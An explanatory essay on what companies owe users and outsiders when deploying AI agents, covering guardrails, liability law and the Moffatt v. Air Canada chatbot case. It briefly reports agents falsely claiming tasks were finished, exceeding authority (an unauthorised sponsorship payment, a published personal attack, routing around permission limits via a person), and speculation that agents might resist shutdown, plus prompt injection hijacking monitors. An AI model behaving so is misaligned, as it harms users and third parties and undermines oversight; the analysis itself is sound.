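# Corporate obligations to users and society when deploying AI agents

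## AI agents, the companies behind them and what a guardrail is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited supervision. The tools are ordinary software, such as booking systems, payment services, email accounts and databases. Companies use agents to issue refunds, process insurance claims, write and run code, and deal with customers. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent changes records and moves money itself, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone has read its output. One view is that a company's obligations to the people its agent serves or affects include, at least, putting guardrails in place. Guardrails are technical or organisational measures that limit what an agent can do, or that detect, stop or repair harm.

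### From answering to acting

In a hypothetical case, a travel company runs an agent that rebooks customers whose flights are cancelled. Late one Friday, an airline cancels a customer's flight to Lisbon and moves her to a Sunday evening flight. At 12:20 a.m., she opens the travel company's app and types that she has to be in Lisbon by three tomorrow. Her sister is getting married on Saturday afternoon.

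A chatbot would reply with the airline's cancellation rules and perhaps a list of flights. The customer would read the list, notice anything odd, and make the booking herself, whereas an agent makes the booking for her. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, describes the difference as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

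In the rebooking case, the goal is to get the customer to Lisbon by three o'clock tomorrow. The agent plans to find the booking, search for flights, check the fare rules, exchange the ticket and correct the accommodation. Its first tool call queries the booking system. The result shows one passenger, one free change remaining, and a room at a small guesthouse until Monday, which the customer arranged herself and added to the app. The agent then searches for flights, and the results shape its next step.

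It is already Saturday by the clock, so the agent takes "tomorrow" to mean Sunday. The mistake does no harm while the agent is only planning and searching for flights. Then it finds a flight that lands at noon on Sunday, uses the customer's one free change to book it, and emails the guesthouse to cancel Saturday night. The new ticket allows no further changes. By the time the customer wakes, another traveller has bought the last seat on the Saturday morning flight.

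The misreading became hard to undo at the moment of the exchange, when the agent went from reading data to changing it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, treats both of these as factors in an agent's risk: whether it can only read from a system or also write to it, and whether anyone can easily reverse what it writes. An agent that schedules meetings scores better on the second count than one that emails people outside the company. (IMDA published that version in January and updated it on 20 May, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports.)

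Speed makes matters worse because an agent can compare options, accept terms and pay in one quick run, and the user never sees these as separate decisions. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the DRCF, the forum in which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital markets, calls this "bundling". If the Lisbon customer had chosen the flight herself, she would have noticed the wrong date at once.

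An agent is also more likely to make a mistake on a longer task, because small error rates compound. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a twenty-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

No sharp line separates agents from other software. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and "workflow" for those that follow a path fixed in code. The travel company could have built a workflow that always offers the next three flights and waits for a click. It would have been more predictable, but of little use to a customer whose problem its designers had not foreseen. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats the distinction as a matter of degree. It describes a system as more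 agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it adapts to the unexpected, and the less supervision it needs.

### Who controls what

Anthropic describes an agent as having four parts: the model; the harness, which is the set of instructions and limits around the model; the tools; and the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can access. Different parties control them, and a fault in any one can undermine good work on the others.

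The developer trains the model or builds the agent product. In the rebooking case, two companies share this role. An AI laboratory trained the model, and a software firm used it to build a customer-service agent that it sells to travel companies. The laboratory influences whether the model asks for clarification or proceeds when an instruction is ambiguous. Anthropic, for instance, puts Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. The software firm decides whether its product has an approval feature and how much the product logs.

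The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and decides what it is allowed to access and do. It connected the agent to the ticketing system and the email account, and it could have required the customer's consent before the agent exchanged any ticket. It also knows details of its business that a model developer has no reason to know, such as how many stranded passengers write in after midnight.

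The customer is a user, meaning someone who gives the agent its task or whom the agent serves. She controls her instruction and any settings the app offers. A call centre employee who typed the request for her would also be a user.

The guesthouse owner is an outsider, meaning anyone an agent affects who neither deployed it nor agreed to deal with it. She acted on an email sent on a guest's behalf and now has an empty room on a Saturday night, though she had almost no control over what happened.

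Shavit and colleagues give a similar example to show how several parties can share responsibility for a harm. A user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have done the shopping himself, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, which DRCF calls the "many hands problem". Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody always has a reason to prevent it.

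Developer, deployer and user are roles, and one company can hold several. A travel company that builds its own agent is both developer and deployer, as is an AI laboratory that lets its own agent handle its customers' billing. A company can also take on a role without meaning to. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that a deployer that modifies or fine-tunes a system may become its "provider", the EU's word for developer, and take on heavier duties. The share of responsibility attached to each role also varies. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, the user may bear more responsibility when a doctor runs a diagnostic agent in a hospital, while the app's maker may bear more when a consumer runs one at home.

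### Guardrails by function

Guardrails differ in function and timing. The first three functions below work before an action takes effect, and the others work while the agent runs or after damage has occurred.

| Function | What the measure does | In the rebooking case |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Gives the agent only the access its task needs ("least privilege") | The agent can read the guesthouse reservation but cannot email anyone outside the company |
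| Requiring approval | Makes the agent wait for a person's consent before certain acts | The customer sees "Sunday, no further changes" and must confirm |
| Testing | Brings errors to light before customers meet them | Staff run old requests, late-night ones included, through a copy of the booking system |
| Monitoring | Checks live activity and flags what looks wrong | An alert goes off when the agent gives up a room the customer still wants |
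| Logging | Records instructions, actions and approvals | The log shows the customer's message, its time and the date the agent inferred |
| Stopping | Lets a person halt one task or the whole agent | Staff cut the agent off from ticketing after the first complaints |
| Repairing | Reverses the act or makes good the loss | The company buys a Saturday seat on another airline and pays the guesthouse |

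The hard part of requiring user approval is deciding which actions need it. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and counts permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible ones. Asking about every action defeats the purpose, because people who face dozens of prompts stop reading them. Anthropic reports this of its own users and offers a mode in which Claude first shows its whole plan for the user to edit or approve. The wording of a request matters as much as its timing. A prompt that included the word "Sunday" would have given the Lisbon customer enough information to decide, whereas "Confirm exchange?" would have given none.

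Telling an agent not to do something is also different from making it unable to. An instruction never to use up a customer's last free change works only as long as the model follows it, while a ticketing system that rejects the exchange without the customer's confirmation code does not depend on the model. Even a hard limit can fail, because, as Shavit and colleagues point out, an agent without permission for some act may email a person who then performs it. Something similar happened at the guesthouse, where the agent had no access to the owner's reservation book and the owner struck out the booking herself.

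If the monitor is a second AI system, it may be vulnerable to the same attacks as the agent it watches. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will process, a technique called prompt injection, and those instructions may also hijack the monitor when it reads them. This is why using several kinds of guardrail together is common advice. Testing can't replace the other guardrails, because nobody can predict every odd request that customers will make.

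### Where an obligation comes from

To say that the travel company "should have" required approval can mean four different things, and the consequences of falling short differ for each.

It can be a moral claim. Many people would say that the company wronged both the customer and the guesthouse owner, regardless of the terms of any document, because it created the risk and could have reduced it cheaply. Breaching a moral duty justifies blame and gives the injured person a claim to an apology and amends, but no court will enforce that claim on moral grounds alone.

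A claim against a company can rest on a contract. The customer accepted the travel company's terms, the travel company signed with the software firm, and the software firm signed with the laboratory. These agreements can set standards of performance, require audits or cap what one side must pay the other. A party that breaks its promise may owe damages or a refund, and a serious breach may allow the other side to end the contract. Usually only the parties to a contract can sue under it, so the guesthouse owner, who has no contract with the travel company, has no claim under these agreements.

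The law also imposes duties that apply without any agreement. An injured person can sue for compensation under some of them, and a public authority can enforce others by investigating, ordering changes or imposing a fine. One agent can fall under several authorities at once. The DRCF, a forum of four regulators, gives the example of a retailer's assistant that changes orders and issues refunds within preset spending limits, which could be subject to data protection, financial, online safety, consumer and competition rules. It says an organisation is no less responsible for complying with these rules when its agent acts autonomously.

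Finally, a company may have made a voluntary commitment. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), for example, sets out principles for the company's own agents, including keeping humans in control and protecting privacy. A company that ignores its own principles often risks only damage to its reputation and the loss of customers. But a commitment can become a legal duty if the company copies it into a contract, or misleads consumers by advertising a safeguard that does not exist. Courts may also consider what careful companies commonly do when deciding what care the law requires, and Shavit and colleagues offered their list of practices partly for that use.

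### Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

Legal claims for compensation outside contract take three main forms. English law is the example here because in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a long statement on unintended harm from AI. The statement does not bind any judge, and few cases on AI liability have reached the courts. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

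Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others), fell below the required standard, and caused foreseeable harm as a result. According to Whittaker, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, while the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee. A travel company can use its guardrails, such as testing its agent and requiring approval for exchanges, as evidence that it took care, and Pinsent Masons regards policies and safeguards of this kind as a business's best defence. The guesthouse owner would still struggle to recover the loss from one empty night, because English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss between strangers.

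Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong in this way even when the employer was not careless. The taskforce says the doctrine does not extend to AI agents in English law, even if they work much as employees do, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. The doctrine still applies to people who work with AI. If an employee at the travel company carelessly dismissed the alert about the guesthouse room, the company could be liable for the employee's mistake.

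Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The main example is liability for defective products. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defects in goods, but Whittaker reports that an AI system consisting only of software probably does not count as "goods". The Act would cover a delivery robot but probably not the rebooking agent. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, intends to look at that gap.

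### How widely companies use agents

In March 2026 DRCF placed most working systems on the second and third of five levels of autonomy. At the second level, an assistant proposes steps and a person carries them out. At the third, an "operator" completes a bounded job from start to finish once someone has authorised it, as the rebooking agent does. By November, 88 per cent of enterprises were using or testing agents, and most still needed a human in the loop, according to a survey by the automation company Zapier reported in *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026). Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figure counts a small trial the same as an agent that handles customers' money every day.

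## The argument that deployers owe a duty, and the objections

The argument that a deployer owes people guardrails starts from five claims about the company that puts an agent to work:

1. The deployer chooses what the agent can reach and do.
2. The deployer profits from giving the agent those powers.
3. The deployer can foresee the typical ways in which agents fail.
4. The people an agent serves or affects often cannot protect themselves from it.
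5. The agent cannot answer for the harm it does.

If these claims hold, the deployer should provide reasonable guardrails and make amends when they fail. This conclusion also needs a moral principle, because no duty follows from facts alone. The usual principle is that anyone who exposes others to a foreseeable risk for their own gain should take reasonable steps to reduce it. Few people reject this principle, but there is disagreement about which steps are reasonable and which company should take them.

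### Duties to users and duties to the public

The deployer's control over the agent is a reason to think the deployer owes a duty to everyone the agent can harm. The travel company in the rebooking case put both the customer and the guesthouse owner at risk when it connected its agent to ticketing and email.

A company can also foresee the types of failure its agents are prone to, and the argument does not require it to foresee each particular one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands on isolated machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Some obeyed strangers, disclosed private information or reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. These agents had no restrictions on their tools, so the study gives a good idea of what kinds of failure to expect, but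 not of how often a well-guarded agent would fail. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Alexandra Frye adds that even when nobody could have foreseen a harm, the company still has duties to respond, for example with quick repair and fair compensation.

A company's profit bears differently on the claims of users and outsiders. The customer paid the travel company and relied on it, so she has a claim to fair treatment in that exchange. The guesthouse owner received nothing from the agent, and her complaint is that the company kept the savings from automation while she bore part of the cost.

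The guesthouse owner also had less chance to protect herself than the customer did. The customer could have chosen another travel company, or written "Saturday" instead of "tomorrow". The owner had no say in whether an agent would write to her, and no way of knowing that the email was based on a misreading. The claim about vulnerability is therefore stronger for outsiders than for users, although the law often protects outsiders less.

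An AI agent cannot answer for its own actions, so some person or company must. The argument for holding the deployer responsible rather than the developer also depends on who controls the agent.

A duty to the public at large is harder to establish. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives the example of an agent that runs an online shop and serves its owner well by pricing unfairly or buying goods that do great environmental damage. He concludes that loyalty to the user alone is too narrow a goal for an agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that billions of agents could obey existing law and still do damage together, through rapid small decisions that are individually harmless. No single deployer could foresee or prevent such harm, so a rule that binds all deployers would suit it better than a duty on each to install its own guardrails.

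### Whom a company serves

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against social duties for business. He argued that a corporate executive works for the company's owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the rules of law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than the company's interest justifies is spending other people's money on a public purpose. This amounts to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he considered a job for an elected government.

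Much spending on guardrails would pass this test. An approval step that saves more in refunds and lost customers than it costs is in the owners' interest, and a step the law requires is part of the rules. The dispute is about guardrails that protect only strangers, that no law requires, and that bring the company no return. A check on emails to guesthouses might be an example.

Even there, Friedman gives the company less support than he might seem to. He defends the market because all cooperation in it is voluntary, so anyone who does not benefit can stay out, but the guesthouse owner could not. Friedman also accepts that politics must decide some matters on which people cannot all agree. His position therefore allows a law that protects outsiders, but not an executive who protects them at the owners' expense on conscience alone.

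R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, developed the main rival view. *Stockholders and Stakeholders* (Freeman and Reed, 1983) proposes two definitions of a stakeholder. The narrow one covers any group or individual on whom an organisation depends for its survival. The wide one covers anyone who can affect the organisation's objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. The customer fits both definitions, at least as one of many customers, but the guesthouse owner fits only the wide one. Fitting either definition does not by itself give anyone a right. Freeman and Reed preferred the wide definition for a strategic reason: managers need to plan for groups that can help or hinder them, including hostile ones.

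Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) stated the moral claim more clearly in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"*, a later reply to defenders of shareholder value. They argued that shareholders' rights are real but limited, and cannot excuse violating the rights of others. They also wanted the parties to a deal to pay for its safeguards instead of pushing the cost onto people outside it. On their view, the travel company and its customers, not the guesthouse, should bear the cost of preventing false cancellations in the rebooking case.

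Stakeholder theory is weaker on how much protection each group should get when interests conflict. Freeman and colleagues think critics exaggerate this problem, because neglected groups will leave, which gives managers a reason to keep everyone satisfied. That reasoning works for customers and suppliers, but not for outsiders, who have no deal with the company to leave.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a more definite but narrower standard for states and companies. John Ruggie, a UN special representative, proposed them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They have three parts: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect those rights, and access to remedy for victims. Under Principle 13, which the Carter Center reproduces,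 a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm through its own activities, and should address such harm when it occurs. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

This fits the supply chain of an agent well. A hospital whose agent publishes patients' records has caused the harm, so it should both stop the leak and put things right. The laboratory that trained the model may be linked to the harm only through a customer, but it should still try to prevent a recurrence. The responsibility applies even without a contract with the victim, but only when a human right is at stake, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. One empty guesthouse room would probably not qualify.

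### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law focus on the costs of accidents and precautions. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in 1970 that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to act, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive precaution. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, saying that a court should look for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison.

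The restatement matters in the rebooking case. The customer looks like the cheapest cost avoider only in hindsight. She could have prevented everything with almost no effort by typing a date, but she had no reason to think that "tomorrow" was risky just after midnight. The travel company could see thousands of such messages and change one setting for all of them. The guesthouse owner could have protected herself only by telephoning every guest who cancelled.

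Kolt proposes a similar test for agents, but would allocate liability according to both each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who has the results of safety tests, who can change the agent's design or operation, and who has the money and technical staff. The two criteria can conflict, as when a small travel agency controls its agent's permissions but has almost no money, while the laboratory has ample funds but cannot see the ticketing system.

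Kolt prefers this test to one based on blame because a blame test could let companies use an agent's autonomy as an excuse. Traditional agency law, which covers people who act for others, bases a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs partly on how much control the principal has. If courts applied that rule to software unchanged, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

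Liability rules that depend on intention leave another gap. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Software has no such state of mind, so a company could escape liability for a program's statements when it would be liable if an employee had written them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable results of its actions, or hold the people behind it to a standard of care that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. They argue that the law considers a defendant's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, such as the freedom to speak without fear of liability for an honest mistake, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

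A company should therefore not owe less care because it has replaced a person with an AI agent. It owes whatever duty the work calls for, whether that is reasonable care or the undivided loyalty of a trustee. Schneier (2026) makes the same point through incentives in *AI and Liability*. A business that is held responsible for its human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for its AI would have a reason to replace them with AI even where the AI does worse. UK consumer guidance also compares AI agents to employees.

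Critics object to calling AI software an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that Ayres and Balkin, among others, apply a "duck test", when software may look and act like an agent without being one in law. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that it is not one. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. This criticism does little to weaken the main argument, because Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on those people anyway. A company whose instrument causes harm can still have been careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring it.

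### How much care is enough: the Hand formula

A duty to take reasonable care needs some measure of what is reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand offered one in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. Let B be the cost, or burden, of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A company that omits the precaution is careless if

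B < P × L.

Few precautions prevent every accident, so the burden of a precaution (B) should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove. English courts weigh much the same factors, usually without a formula.

Invented figures for the travel company show how the formula works. Its agent handles 200,000 rebookings a year, and 1 in 10,000 goes badly wrong, which makes 20 harmful rebookings. Each costs somebody £3,000, so the expected loss is £60,000 a year.

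The company could require a customer's approval for risky actions, such as using up the last free change on a ticket. There are 4,000 such actions a year, and each approval costs £2 in staff time and delay, or £8,000 in total. If the approvals prevent 80% of the loss, they save £48,000, six times their cost, so leaving them out would be careless.

The same arithmetic also limits the duty. Approval for all 200,000 rebookings would cost £400,000 and save only £60,000 even if it prevented every harmful one, so the formula does not require it.

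The result depends on a probability that the company may not know. If only 1 rebooking in 100,000 went badly wrong, approvals would save £4,800 and no longer justify their cost. The break-even point is 1 in 60,000. A trial would do little to show whether the agent's failure rate is above or below that. In a trial of 5,000 rebookings, an agent with the higher failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 61% chance of causing no serious harm. A trial without serious harm is therefore weak evidence that approvals are unnecessary, particularly for an agent that has just gained new powers.

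Rare catastrophes are a worse problem. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a fault makes the agent cancel thousands of tickets in one night, at a cost of £30 million. The expected loss is £30,000, half that from the ordinary mistakes. But if the company has assets of £2 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is £2,000, and its customers and other creditors bear the rest. The formula gives the right answer only if the whole loss is counted, and the company has no financial reason to count more than the £2 million it could lose.

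Some harms also have no obvious price. The £3,000 might cover a new flight and a hotel, but no amount of money would give the customer back her sister's wedding. Leaving such harms out treats them as worth nothing, while including them means inventing a number. The calculation also ignores who loses. A pound the company saves counts the same as a pound the guesthouse owner loses, although she never agreed to the risk. People who start from rights, as the UN principles do, would object to that even if every figure were correct.

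### Five objections

Companies often reply that users consented, since they accepted the terms and everyone knows that AI makes mistakes. Schneier reports that a German court rejected a version of this defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the summaries for themselves. Checking is even harder with an agent, which may have acted before the user sees anything to check.

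What someone agreed to also matters. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. After he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to try to get him in, but he had not consented to a five-figure payment.

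Yao gives consent some weight. A user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode, after a clear and specific warning in proportion to the risk, may have to bear part of the loss. That seems right, but the user's consent can only shift loss between the company and the user. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had given the agent wide freedom and had not reviewed the post. The operator's consent could not count as the maintainer's.

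Another objection is that responsibility is divided among too many parties for any one company to bear it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, show how this can help those parties avoid liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and it creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer made a general-purpose tool, so each can deny having known or intended what happened.

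Frye answers that responsibility requires control, knowledge and a reasonable alternative, and that these do not disappear just because several companies are involved. In business use, she argues, the deployer typically sets the goals, guardrails and monitoring. This generalisation fits a bank better than a florist who has bought a finished product with two settings. Still, the florist chose to buy the product and connect it to customers' orders, so she has some duty, though it should be smaller because she has less control.

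The objection that the developer is better placed than the deployer is partly right. Only the developer can retrain a model that misreads dates, and it can build an approval feature once for thousands of customers. But the developer does not know that this travel company's tickets allow one free change. It may be most efficient for the developer to build the feature and the deployer to switch it on for the right actions. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that, for language models that defame people, each company's duties depend on whether it trains the model, adapts it or offers it to the public. They would require designers to adopt reasonable safeguards, including filters, testing and updates, and would not accept a warning to users as a substitute for careful design.

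Setting the developer's standard is complicated because agency law expects more of agents with special skills. An agent built for medicine or travel might therefore have to meet a higher standard than a general one doing the same job. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe.

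Caution also has costs. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues, with examples from the printing press to ChatGPT, that protecting the future from the law matters more than strengthening the law against it. An agent that waits for approval at midnight may lose the last seat on the flight its customer needs, and B should include that loss. If each of the 4,000 approvals carries a 1% chance of losing a seat worth £200, the yearly cost doubles to £16,000, still well below the £48,000 saved. With other figures, the approval step could fail the test, and the company would then have no duty to add it.

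Ayres and Balkin point out that strict standards do not silence a program in the way they might silence a person, because a program cannot be afraid to speak. But its owner may withdraw a useful service for fear of lawsuits. Their better answer is that a standard of reasonable care can adapt as technology improves. Today a user should verify what a language model reports about someone's crimes, but relying on the answer may become reasonable if errors become rare enough.

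The last objection is that the agent itself should be liable. In 2017, the European Parliament considered "electronic personhood" for robots, and in 2026 President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents these ideas alongside the historian Yuval Noah Harari's reply that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Kolt considers whether developers could build agents that care about such penalties. An agent that valued its own money might put its interests before its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

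Supporters of personhood can point out that corporations have no bodies either. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), answers that for two thousand years such legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. Giving it a fund to pay victims would help only up to the size of the fund. Mukherjee and Chang explain that under Roman law, a slave could trade with a similar fund, called the *peculium*, and creditors could usually recover from the master only up to its value. But a master who had ordered the transaction owed the full amount. Without a similar rule for AI agents, a company could give its agent a small fund and a dangerous job, and leave victims to bear any losses beyond the fund.

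*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing an agent's conduct to people and companies. This approach is simpler and leaves responsibility with someone who can install a guardrail.

### Negligence and strict liability compared

A duty to take reasonable care leads naturally to liability for negligence. Some scholars would go further and impose strict liability. The invented figures from the rebooking case show what strict liability would change, assuming that every victim claims successfully and that courts apply the Hand formula correctly.

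| Approval required for | Cost of approvals | Expected harm that remains | Company's total cost under negligence | Company's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No actions | £0 | £60,000 | £48,000 | £60,000 |
| 4,000 risky actions | £8,000 | £12,000 | £8,000 | £20,000 |
| All 200,000 rebookings | £400,000 | £0 at best | £400,000 | £400,000 |

Under negligence, a careless company pays £48,000 rather than £60,000, because it is liable only for the harm that approvals would have prevented. Negligence and strict liability both give the company a reason to require approval for the 4,000 risky actions and no others. They differ over who bears the £12,000 of harm that remains even with those approvals. The victims bear it under negligence, because the company was careful, while under strict liability the company pays and can spread the cost across all its customers at 6p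 a rebooking.

That 6p affects how much the company uses its agent. If a type of rebooking earns 5p in profit and causes 6p of expected harm, a careful company will keep offering it under negligence but stop under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for guardrails that no court has considered. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify the missing precaution and show that it was worth its cost, usually with evidence that the company holds.

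One argument for negligence is that a customer who is sure of full compensation has less reason to check a date, unless the law reduces awards for carelessness. Negligence also gives companies a clear reward for investing in guardrails. Yao worries that developers who face unpredictable liability will hold back useful products or move to friendlier jurisdictions.

Strict liability seems more attractive for harm to outsiders, who could not take precautions and did not share in the benefits, than for harm to users who chose the service and its settings. European product liability law already applies a form of it to software. Liability rules don't help a victim if the company can't pay, so some scholars propose compulsory insurance or compensation funds. Yao supports insurance but warns that it could make companies careless unless those with good guardrails pay lower premiums.

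### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

"Reasonable care" is too vague for a developer to build to easily. One response is to judge an AI system's conduct against that of an imagined "reasonable robot", an approach that *Superintelligence and Law* traces to the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard applies instead to how the company built the system. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, in which people who act together fit their plans to each other and adjust as they go. An AI agent does not share a plan in this sense, although users often behave as if it did. Yao would therefore require developers to build in features that serve some of the same functions as a shared plan.

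The agent must describe any high-risk action and obtain confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. When the agent gives advice that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During long tasks, it must check at sensible points that it is still pursuing what the user wanted, a requirement Yao calls "runtime grounding". The company that controls the system's records must keep logs that reveal any tampering.

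In the rebooking case, the agent needed confirmation for the exchange because the new ticket allowed no changes, and for the cancellation because it affected the guesthouse. Stating that it took "tomorrow" to mean Sunday would have met the requirement to show uncertainty. Checking the new arrival date against the customer's original booking would have been a form of grounding.

Yao would use the logs to decide who pays. A court would look for the user's goal, a chain of steps connecting it to the harmful act, the permissions in force, and any high-risk action that went ahead without confirmation. The Lisbon log contains a goal and a connected chain of steps, so the agent was still working on the customer's task. Yao compares a user in this position to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's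 methods. Here, the company that let the agent choose its methods without a check would be liable for them. If an agent abandons the user's goal for another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The standard is easier to apply than a general test of reasonableness because a judge can find out whether an approval feature existed without understanding how the model works. But an approval feature can be useless, like the prompt that reads only "Confirm exchange?". Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approvals, and that nobody has yet tested whether the four requirements improve users' decisions.

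It is also mainly a standard for developers, and may not cover a deployer that buys an agent with every feature and switches half of them off. Mukherjee and Chang would cover that case by treating an agent's safety architecture as evidence of the care taken by everyone who shaped it, from the developer to the user. Either approach depends on good records, which are usually controlled by the company most likely to face a claim. Yao would let courts count missing or selective logs against that company and, in some cases, require it to prove that it was not at fault.

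## Air Canada's chatbot and UK consumer law: duties to customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal upheld a passenger's claim over a chatbot's wrong answer, in a dispute about a discount of about 650 Canadian dollars. The airline's defence resembled two of the objections to a deployer's duty: that the software should be held responsible for its own answers, and that users can check those answers.

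### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website that ruled out requests made after travel.

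Moffatt also called the airline that day and learned that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late requests. Moffatt paid the full fare of $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home, then applied for the discount on 17 November.

Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The representative also pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

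Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the claim on written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that terms in its tariff protected it. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected it because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

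Moffatt had not named a legal basis for the claim, so Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement. The claimant must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

The duty of care came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, and Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. In response to the claim that it had been careless, the airline said the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers found that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely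 on the chatbot, since Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The tariff defence failed because Air Canada described the terms without submitting them as evidence. A company that submitted clear terms might do better, at least where the law does not invalidate such terms as unfair.

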